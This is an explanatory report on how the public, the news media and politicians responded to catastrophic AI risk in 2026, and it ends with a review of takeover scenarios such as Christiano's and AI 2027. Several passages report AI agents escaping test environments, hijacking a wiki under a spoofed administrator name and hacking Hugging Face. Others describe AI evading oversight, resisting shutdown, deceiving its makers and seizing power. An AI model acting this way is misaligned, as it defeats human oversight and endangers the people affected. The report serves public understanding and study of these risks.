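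For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger varied the tone of articles about catastrophic AI risk rather than their topic. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three covered the risk that future systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. The first then focused on the dangers, the second focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

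The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the roughly 300 people who read it rated existential risk a 7, compared with 2% of a control group of about the same size. The share who answered 1 was a third of the control group's. The frightening article also increased support the most for a proposed six-month pause in some AI development.

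Readers of the hopeful article gave the highest average support for a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level, but the differences among them were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that hope works better than fear. Roniger attributes part of the hopeful article's lead to readers finding it more credible and thinking that regulation would work. People who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation, whichever article they had read. These results fit the part of Witte's model about remedies but don't support the idea that fear backfires.

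Roniger acknowledges, among other weaknesses, that the study, funded by Lightspeed Grants, tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could have produced the result. The articles slightly raised people's intentions to read or talk more about the subject, but nobody checked whether they did. Roniger declines to give firm advice from this study alone, and notes that Republicans already saw more risk than others but supported regulation less. A more frightening message would presumably be the wrong way to win their support.

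Roniger's experiment also weakens Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their own experiment, that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. People find it less compelling than jobs or children when they have to choose. Yet Roniger's participants who read a single article about catastrophe became more favourable to regulation than those who read none of the articles. A campaign that can buy only one advertisement should probably choose one about jobs, but one about existential risk could still be useful.

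### Data centers as a comparison

Opponents of a data center know where it will stand, how it might affect their electricity bills and who can refuse the permit. On 3 November 2026, opponents won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes votes across ten states in which people cited electricity costs, land use and local control.

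The requests were also specific. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, voted to write a ban on data centers into the city's charter, while Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large operators that want tax breaks. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) explains that in Texas, the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico called for an end to a sales tax exemption projected to cost about $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, running for governor, called on the incumbent to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Both candidates won. A Texan who agreed with Hinojosa knew which official to write to and what to ask for.

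Some of the difference comes from how ballot measures work. Each measure covers one issue, so a voter can oppose a data center without thinking it matters more than inflation. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community. When officials put such a common opinion to a vote, it wins, even if people rarely think about it otherwise. Campaigners also tend to push for measures where they expect to win. A national referendum on pausing AI might pass too, but the United States doesn't hold national referendums.

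Opposition to data centers may also be largely separate from worry about AI. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to local data centers rose while opinion of AI barely changed. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still not want a noisy data center nearby. The comparison shows that people act readily when they know the harm, the place and the decision-maker. It doesn't show that worry about extinction would become as effective with those details, because even a believable account of extinction wouldn't tie the danger to a particular place.

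The local campaigns could nevertheless slow AI development more than any warning about extinction has, even though most of the people responsible were probably thinking about their electricity bills. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the vote to expect short-term moratoria affecting about 45% of the planned expansion in US data center capacity.

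### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Candidates in the 2026 midterms campaigned on particular harms and mostly left extinction alone, as we would expect if specific grievances are easier to act on than general worry. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centers, and the safety of children who use chatbots. Jobs and children were also the top themes in the Trippenbach test, but this isn't fully independent confirmation, since campaigns choose their themes with much the same kind of polling.

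*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that the Democrats' campaign committee suggested messages about AI and data centers in almost half of the key House races. Many of these messages attacked Republicans for backing tax breaks for developers. Extinction was rarely mentioned, though in at least one advertisement, in Montana, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause it.

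Polls differ widely on how much AI and data centers mattered to voters. In the New York Times/Siena poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue to their vote, against 22% for the economy. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI came last, at 1%, in a post-election survey by the Republican firm Cygnal. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) bases its title on similar exit polling.

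These results are compatible. In the first two polls, people had to choose one issue, while in the exit poll they could call any number of issues major. Naming AI in the exit poll also prompted people to think of it. Most voters (56%) were willing to say AI mattered, but it was hardly ever the issue that mattered most to them (1%). Neither figure measures how many votes AI changed.

The election results don't settle the question either. Newsweek counted 13 supporters of faster AI adoption among 15 defeated House Republicans, but without the share of supporters among Republicans who kept their seats, the count can't show that their record on AI hurt them. Two anti-industry campaign groups targeted 11 candidates, and Gage notes that all of them lost. But the Democrats won heavily, and vulnerable candidates were losing for many reasons.

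Hashim and colleagues conclude that AI mattered mainly by adding to broader concerns about corruption, job loss and electricity bills. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, described a vaguer worry in a Newsweek webinar that Mills reported on. He said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" and felt that the world was slipping out of their control. If he is right, worry about AI influenced the election without becoming more specific, and it was candidates who connected it to a tax break or a power bill.

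### Worry as permission to act

Politicians may not need the public to be specific. On this view, general worry matters because it shows that voters will accept restrictions on AI, and legislators can settle the details. Political scientists sometimes call this a permissive consensus. Trahan (2026) reads the midterms this way in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. She is a Democratic member of Congress with her own AI bill, so she has a political interest in this reading, but some evidence supports it. In the Cygnal survey, voters who had hardly considered AI when voting still named AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug makers, among the industries Democrats should crack down on.

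The reaction in Congress to the September warnings also supports her, because politicians responded to a low-ranking researcher who had said nothing new about how the danger would arise. According to Axios, the alarm was bipartisan within about a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been among the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks frightening and said guardrails were needed.

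The lawmakers mostly proposed old ideas. Representative Ted Lieu renewed a push for a "kill switch" for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence, organised a briefing for senators. Representative Don Beyer asked colleagues for "broad action on AI regulation" but didn't specify what it should be. Fear drew new attention to existing proposals, but it didn't help anyone choose between a kill switch and a moratorium, which address different dangers.

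Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public does not rank an issue highly, elites and institutions decide the outcome. In 2025 they expected that to favour the AI industry, but elites have since become less united. Hashim expects AI companies to tone down their opposition to regulation. He thinks a bill requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models could pass in early 2027, though President Trump would still have to sign it. If that happens while only a few percent of Americans name AI as their top issue, it will be good evidence that permission was enough.

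The Democrats haven't agreed on how to use that permission. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture, because the Democrats who won are very different from one another and agree on little. WilmerHale predicts hearings and subpoenas on subjects including chip exports, military uses of AI and how companies test their models. Investigations are easier to agree on than laws, since a legislator can question a chief executive without first deciding what the rule should be.

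When the public is worried about AI in general, lawmakers have permission to act, but they can choose something easy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over particular harms will lead to independent audits and safety testing before release, which would help against catastrophic risks too. They admit that it could instead lead only to parental controls and content warnings, which would calm the public and change little else. If Congress passed only those measures, it could fairly say that it had responded to public concern about AI, and voters who had never said which harm they meant would find it hard to disagree.

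## How do news coverage and expert commentary shape what AI risk means to the public?

Many people know about scams or job losses from their own lives, but nobody has seen an AI system cause a global catastrophe. The public learns about that risk from journalists and the experts they quote. In September 2026, a few researchers' posts about extinction dominated cable news, but the headlines left out much of what the researchers had written.

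### Agenda-setting, framing and amplification

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it in 1972, after asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential election. The voters' ranking of the issues almost perfectly matched the amount of space news outlets had given them, with a correlation of 0.97. Journalists might have been following the public's priorities, but a 1982 experiment by Shanto Iyengar and colleagues showed that coverage can also change those priorities. They edited a week of television newscasts, and people who saw extra stories about weak US defences came to consider defence more important.

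The risk of human extinction from AI reached the political agenda suddenly in September 2026. Axios wrote that until 8 September the backlash against AI had centred on tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills. A day later, members of Congress were talking about the end of humanity. Voters' priorities seem to have moved much less, since the cost of living stayed far ahead of AI in that autumn's polls. Coverage tends to have the most influence on issues that, unlike food prices, people can't observe for themselves.

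Robert Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of an issue so that a particular problem, cause or remedy stands out. In the summer of 2026, many reporters wrote that AI agents that had escaped from test environments had gone "rogue". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that the word treats software as a person and hides other issues. In one incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks together. They opened an account under an administrator's name, with one Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike.

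Reporters could write two accurate stories about the wiki. One is about rogue agents, with the machines as the culprit and better control of them as the remedy. The other starts with OpenAI, which seems to have known about the wiki for many months before disclosing it. In that story the company is the culprit, and the remedy could be a disclosure law.

Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the theory of the social amplification of risk in 1988 to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great alarm, while some serious ones cause little. News of a hazard passes through scientists, reporters, officials and campaigners, who can each make it seem more or less serious, and the public reaction may do far more damage than the hazard itself. For example, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths but changed the course of the US nuclear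 industry.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test, one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Over 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. By September, the hack had become the standard example of what an uncontrolled AI might do.

The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than to test. The word "amplification" also implies that the public is more alarmed than it should be, but nobody knows how much alarm the risk of extinction warrants. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% could equally say that the press understated the danger for years.

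### Which harms and speakers get space

Researchers who classify large numbers of articles find that AI news has mostly covered topics other than catastrophe. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), Lu Xian and colleagues sorted 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023. The main topics were business, companies' technical work, regulation and security, and education. The tone was mostly neutral to positive, and business stories were the most favourable.

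Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos compared news from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) and found that outlets in different countries prioritised different AI risks. Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets also emphasised different risks, and used politicised language to describe them. Americans who follow AI news through different outlets may therefore have learned to worry about different risks, which could partly explain why Democrats and Republicans have drifted apart on AI in the polls.

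The best-known count of who is quoted or cited in news coverage of AI dates from 2018, when J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles from six British outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people quoted or cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

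All these samples end before September 2026. By then the industry's message was very different, but reporters still relied on industry sources. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine "AI experts", most of them current or former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such people are worth quoting because they see new models weeks before anyone else does. But whether AI will kill everyone also depends on how armies, power companies and health services would respond, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of those institutions.

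### The September 2026 episode

Jacob Coxon's warning followed at least four similar departures or joint statements since 2023, several of them by much more senior people, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about a million.

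Two announcements in the summer of 2026 gave people something specific to fear. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In the week of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments to secure safety guarantees "before it is too late".

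Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September he posted a seven-part thread on X. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), describes most of it. Coxon began by accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence that could improve itself. He went on to write that AI developers feared the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic kept racing because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He argued that a private company should not make such a decision, and that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary.

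Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied 83 minutes after the post about killing everyone. He said Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported the account. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Marks said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

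The thread drew 142 million views in about 36 hours. By the afternoon of 9 September, senators of both parties had called for guardrails or a halt. That night Coxon told CNN that he was more afraid of AI being used to make itself more intelligent than of anything current models could do. In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The US government had no single response, and the officials who buy AI for the military were among the least receptive. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

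News organisations also had to explain what the researchers meant. Scribner described for Axios how an AI might copy itself, evade oversight and resist being shut down. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) explained why rapid progress worried some experts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development, and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo points out, they agreed about the danger but hardly at all about the remedy. Coxon had raised the idea of a ban, whereas Amodei's proposal did not include halting model training.

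By 17 September, reporters were calling Coxon when other AI news broke. OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, and PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026) featured him discussing his concerns. His warning became part of how viewers understood OpenAI's disclosure.

Commentators have offered several explanations for why this warning spread so much further than earlier ones. According to paddo, the replies made the difference, because nobody senior at the companies said that Coxon was wrong. The view counts give this some support, since on 10 September Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views and the post he was answering had 24.1 million. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, also credits the Hugging Face hack and growing anxiety about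 jobs and data centers. All of this happened at once, so nobody can say how far the thread would have spread without Hubinger's reply or the hack.

### From the posts to the headlines

Fortune's report on Coxon's posts, from the Associated Press, described 100 million views as 100 million people, although X can count the same person several times. Most of the views went to his opening post, which doesn't mention extinction. According to the report's headline, Coxon quit over what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but he spent those three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, with only about four months at Anthropic.

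A more important change was that the headline on Forlini's article attributed the developers' belief to Coxon. He had reported that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but the headline said that he "claims AI could kill us all by 2030". Several colleagues confirmed within hours that developers believe this, but they couldn't confirm in the same way that the belief is true. Because headlines had merged the two claims, the colleagues' replies looked like evidence for both.

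News coverage also confused the dates. "The end of the decade" is about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) told readers that 2030 was its own interpretation. But Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's probability to Coxon and attached the earlier date. The resulting forecast, which nobody had made, is much more alarming than Hubinger's because it assigns the same probability to less than half the time.

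Larger outlets changed the researchers' claims less. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left the ten-year period out of its headline. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) dropped "more than" and added in the summary that the figure applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in Hubinger's post. The headline of McGreevy's Fox Business article, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026), was accurate, but the page's browser title said that a senior official "admits" the risk is greater than 10%, which made a personal estimate sound like a fact that Anthropic had kept quiet. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) introduced robots, though Coxon was concerned about software that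 improves itself.

Hubinger had also said that the risk from existing models was low and that he was worried about future systems improving themselves. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) includes this qualification, quoting the BBC. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年"灭绝人类"概率超10%*, a Chinese news brief of only a few sentences, includes it too, so even very short reports have room for it. Without it, a reader could reasonably conclude that the chatbot on their phone had a one-in-ten chance of killing them.

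Some of the vagueness came from the researchers themselves. The BBC noted that Hubinger had not spelled out how AI might wipe people out. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no proof, named no project to shut down and proposed no legislation. The last complaint is a little unfair, since a temporary ban would presumably need a law. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, thought Coxon's argument was more specific than the summaries suggested. But Coxon described the pressures on AI companies in much more detail than he described how a powerful AI could kill eight billion people.

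Writers of explainers filled that gap with mechanisms that experts in general worry about, which may not be the ones Hubinger had in mind when he wrote "10%". A reader could find Scribner's rogue AI convincing or implausible and still not know whether to agree with Hubinger.

Some commentators blamed the press for failing to explain or challenge the warnings. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that the coverage offered uncomfortably few answers. Heer (2026), in *A.I. Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out of Control*, quotes the technology writer Karl Bode, who complained that reporters had not told people there was no evidence of software about to gain "full human awareness". But Bode also misunderstood the warnings, because the researchers had not claimed there was such evidence. They fear highly capable systems pursuing the wrong goals, which doesn't require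 awareness.

### p(doom) as a news item

Reporters like p(doom) because it fits in a headline and lets them rank experts. The table lists figures that circulated in autumn 2026. One comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview with the safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | None reported | Scribner |
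| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | None reported | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome | None reported | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | "Doom" | None reported | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Maxwell |
| Paul Christiano | 1 in 3 | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | One year, if nobody slows development | Patel |

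Experts may disagree more than they appear to, even though four of the six estimates include values between 10% and 20%. If Amodei's "catastrophic outcome" includes a collapse that most people survive, he could consider extinction much less likely than Hubinger does. An estimate with no time limit could also cover centuries. Other experts are far outside that range. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

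According to Zeteo, Hinton told BBC Newsnight on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. Viewers who had just heard Hubinger's number would naturally have taken this as independent support, although Hinton considers all such estimates, including his own, wild guesses.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that experts should not give a number. Journalists and other non-specialists hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science, and take it as an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right that there is no such record, but it isn't clear that words would be better. If Hubinger had written that there was a "serious risk", some readers would have understood 1% and others 50%, and they would have been just as likely to defer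 to his job title. It would help more if reporters always stated what outcome and period a figure covers, and asked the expert for the reasons behind it.

Christiano's estimate is a better model because he gives an event, a deadline and a condition, and describes a concrete scenario. However, he estimates what AI could do within a year, which gives little indication of whether AI would do it. The interview's title, which includes the phrase "12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", leaves out the condition and the two-in-three chance that it won't happen.

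A survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely particular AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if AI development continued on its current course. In the figures Scribner reports, dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21%, while false information ranked lowest at 12.8%. Adding these figures would not give a single p(doom), because the categories overlap and a catastrophe in this sense can leave nearly everyone alive.

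These figures are more useful to a legislator because each one is relevant to a different policy. They also weaken the usual distinction between everyday and catastrophic harms, because the experts estimated about a one-in-eight chance that false information, which most people know from their social media feeds, would cause a catastrophe within a few years. Events could show whether the experts were right, if people agree on what counts as catastrophic. The much larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because AI researchers answered it in 2023, well before the systems and incidents that people were arguing about in 2026.

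Ranking experts by p(doom) also leaves out those who disagree about something else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

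The three recommend institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A low p(doom) would make them sound complacent and a high one would misstate their argument, so a reporter would have to explain the argument itself, which takes longer than giving a percentage.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the AI industry often argue that warnings of extinction distract from the harm AI already does. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes this argument about the September warnings and describes extinction as a fantasy.

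Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether headlines about catastrophic AI risk make people less concerned about present harms, as critics claim. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK, published in April 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

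Headlines about AI catastrophe increased participants' concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about present harms, including biased decisions and job losses, than about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate should not treat the two as alternatives.

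The experiments are good evidence against the claim that people can worry about only one AI risk at a time, but weaker evidence about attention. People might keep worrying about present harms while paying less attention to them, as happened with climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reading a few headlines is also different from seeing weeks of coverage. And experiments on readers can't show how editors fill a front page or how senators use a hearing, where time spent on superintelligence leaves less for biased hiring software.

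However, the November midterm campaign gives little support to critics who say warnings like those in September crowd out concern about present harms. Such a shift would have been easy to see there, but candidates still campaigned on everyday harms and hardly mentioned extinction.

### Are the warnings marketing or an organised panic?

One criticism is that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that could reach a trillion dollars, and needed to justify enormous spending. Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, doesn't think the danger has to be invented. A sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, whether or not anyone intends it to.

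*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by Ball, goes further and calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. That doesn't fit the history well, since Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Benthall is suspicious of how closely the new warnings coincided with the share sales, but accepts that such concerns are long-standing and motivated many founders of AI companies.

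Serazio's own research also gives some reason to doubt the charge. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The companies advertised convenience to customers, offering to organise book clubs and write children's fan letters. Investors may find danger more impressive, however, so one way to test the charge would be to compare what the companies tell investors with what they tell everyone else.

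Coxon denied in the thread that the warning was a "marketing stunt". He wrote that executives sound calmer in public than in private, whereas executives using fear as marketing would sound more alarmed in public. He also told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the share sale made them rich. The question is fair because Thomas had not given anything up by making the offer, whereas Coxon had left before his shares vested.

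The warnings were also risky for the companies because they gave legislators a reason to ban future products. Axios described AI companies as in "full panic" about politics, fearing that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. This risk makes it less likely that the warnings were a form of advertising.

The charge of marketing fits Amodei's response better than Coxon's resignation. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading developers, and a chief executive who agrees about the danger while continuing to build AI strengthens that reputation. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement was a way to keep control over how fast AI develops. Agreeing would be marketing for the company more than for the technology, and it would work whether or not Amodei is sincere.

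Another charge is that campaigners organised the alarm. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has argued for years that journalists repeat extinction claims too readily. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), she distinguished companies that use fear to promote their technology from activists whose business is fear. Later that year, she estimated that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, had spent about half a billion dollars on organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

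After Coxon resigned, *The Birth of a Panic* (Thorne, 2026), published by the conservative site PJ Media, described an orchestrated launch. There is evidence that someone planned the publicity. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. This timing suggests a press embargo, in which reporters receive a story early and agree not to publish it until a set time.

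Companies and universities use embargoes all the time, and paddo notes that Amodei's essay had a coordinated launch too. An embargo can explain why the thread spread so quickly on the first evening, but not why researchers still employed at Anthropic endorsed it, unless they were part of the plan. The timing of a newspaper story is no evidence that they were. There were also claims about money from fellowships in safety advocacy, which paddo considers weaker evidence but says nobody had answered.

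Half a billion dollars can pay for research, training and conferences, and so affect how many experts on AI extinction risk reporters can call, even if every expert is sincere. AI companies spend far more than that, and they also employ many of the people reporters quote. Journalists could help readers by stating who funds the experts they quote, as many already do when they quote a scientist on a new drug.

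## What do the best-known AI scenarios say will happen?

Well before the warnings of September 2026, several researchers had written accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe. They disagree about what goes wrong. In some scenarios, an AI system deceives its makers and seizes power, while in others, people lose control of the world even though most systems do roughly what their owners ask.

### Two stories without dates, and one with

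*What failure looks like* (March 2019), by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, tells two stories of AI catastrophe, one ending "with a whimper" and the other "with a bang". He thought both were more realistic than the catastrophe he said people imagine, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its creators by surprise.

The "whimper" scenario begins with AI pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Persuading someone to vote for a candidate is easier than helping them work out whether they should, because a campaign can count votes and repeat whatever works. Machine learning is very good at this kind of trial and error. As AI takes over more of business and government, the figures improve but the things they were supposed to measure do not. Automated police departments raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Companies make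 more of their profit by manipulating customers. For a while people notice and correct the targets, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to understand and fix. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while.

The bang in Christiano's account comes from AI systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by searching through a huge number of possible systems for those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would perform well in order to gain more of it, so the search could select it. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But developers improve their systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending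 to.

If influence-seeking systems spread, they make themselves useful as long as doing so helps them gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail. The failures spread, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating once people can no longer recover. Small failures would come first, but a society that handled them well might never have a medium-sized failure that alarmed it.

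Christiano gave no dates and warned that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". Daniel Kokotajlo found the stories useful but wanted dates, durations and numbers, so his *What 2026 looks like* (2021) goes through the future a year at a time. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He argued that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, which is not how real events unfold.

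In this history, chatbots cause great excitement in 2022 and 2023, disappoint people in 2024, and by 2026 help hundreds of millions with everyday tasks. The main harm is propaganda. Governments and political campaigns train models to change people's opinions, and the internet splits into four separately censored territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Nobody loses control of an AI in the published years, but Kokotajlo later disclosed that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027, which he had found difficult and confusing to write. He suspected that many readers had accepted the published years without noticing that they were leading to a takeover.

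### How and why five people wrote *AI 2027*

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after that essay, and he left in 2024 in a public dispute. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, to produce the sequel, *AI 2027*. According to the project's *About Us* page, he wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Dean specialises in computer chips. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

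They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. This process led to the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. They added a more hopeful ending afterwards and found it harder to write, because they had to get from a bad situation to a good outcome. This was close to the backwards method that Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021, so the hopeful ending deserves less weight as a forecast.

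The AI Futures Project also ran its scenario as a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players. The game starts in April 2027, which the group chose as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The outcomes have varied widely. Every game has included cyberattacks, China has invaded Taiwan in some, and a few have ended in a world war.

Despite so much uncertainty, Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to write a detailed story rather than describe general trends, and they gave several reasons. They said very few people had described any plausible path through the development of superintelligence. Working out the whole picture also made them notice questions they had missed, much as the US military learns from war games about Taiwan. And precise predictions let people check years later who was right. They also wanted critics to be equally specific, and offered $2,500 for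 a high-quality alternative scenario and $100 for each error found.

The authors found it hardest to be concrete once the AI in the story becomes more capable than they are. They compare guessing its strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They could have written that the AI finds some way to win, but they thought this would lose much of the project's value. They consider the story much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because until then it mostly extends existing trends.

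*AI 2027* describes a faster pace than most of its authors expected. According to the scenario's *Footnotes*, their median years for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly. He admits that they kept 2027 partly because changing the date would have been annoying.

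### From automated coding to superintelligence

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster, so the company does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of all AI progress. The rest comes from additional computing power, so a multiplier of 10 would make overall progress only about five times faster.

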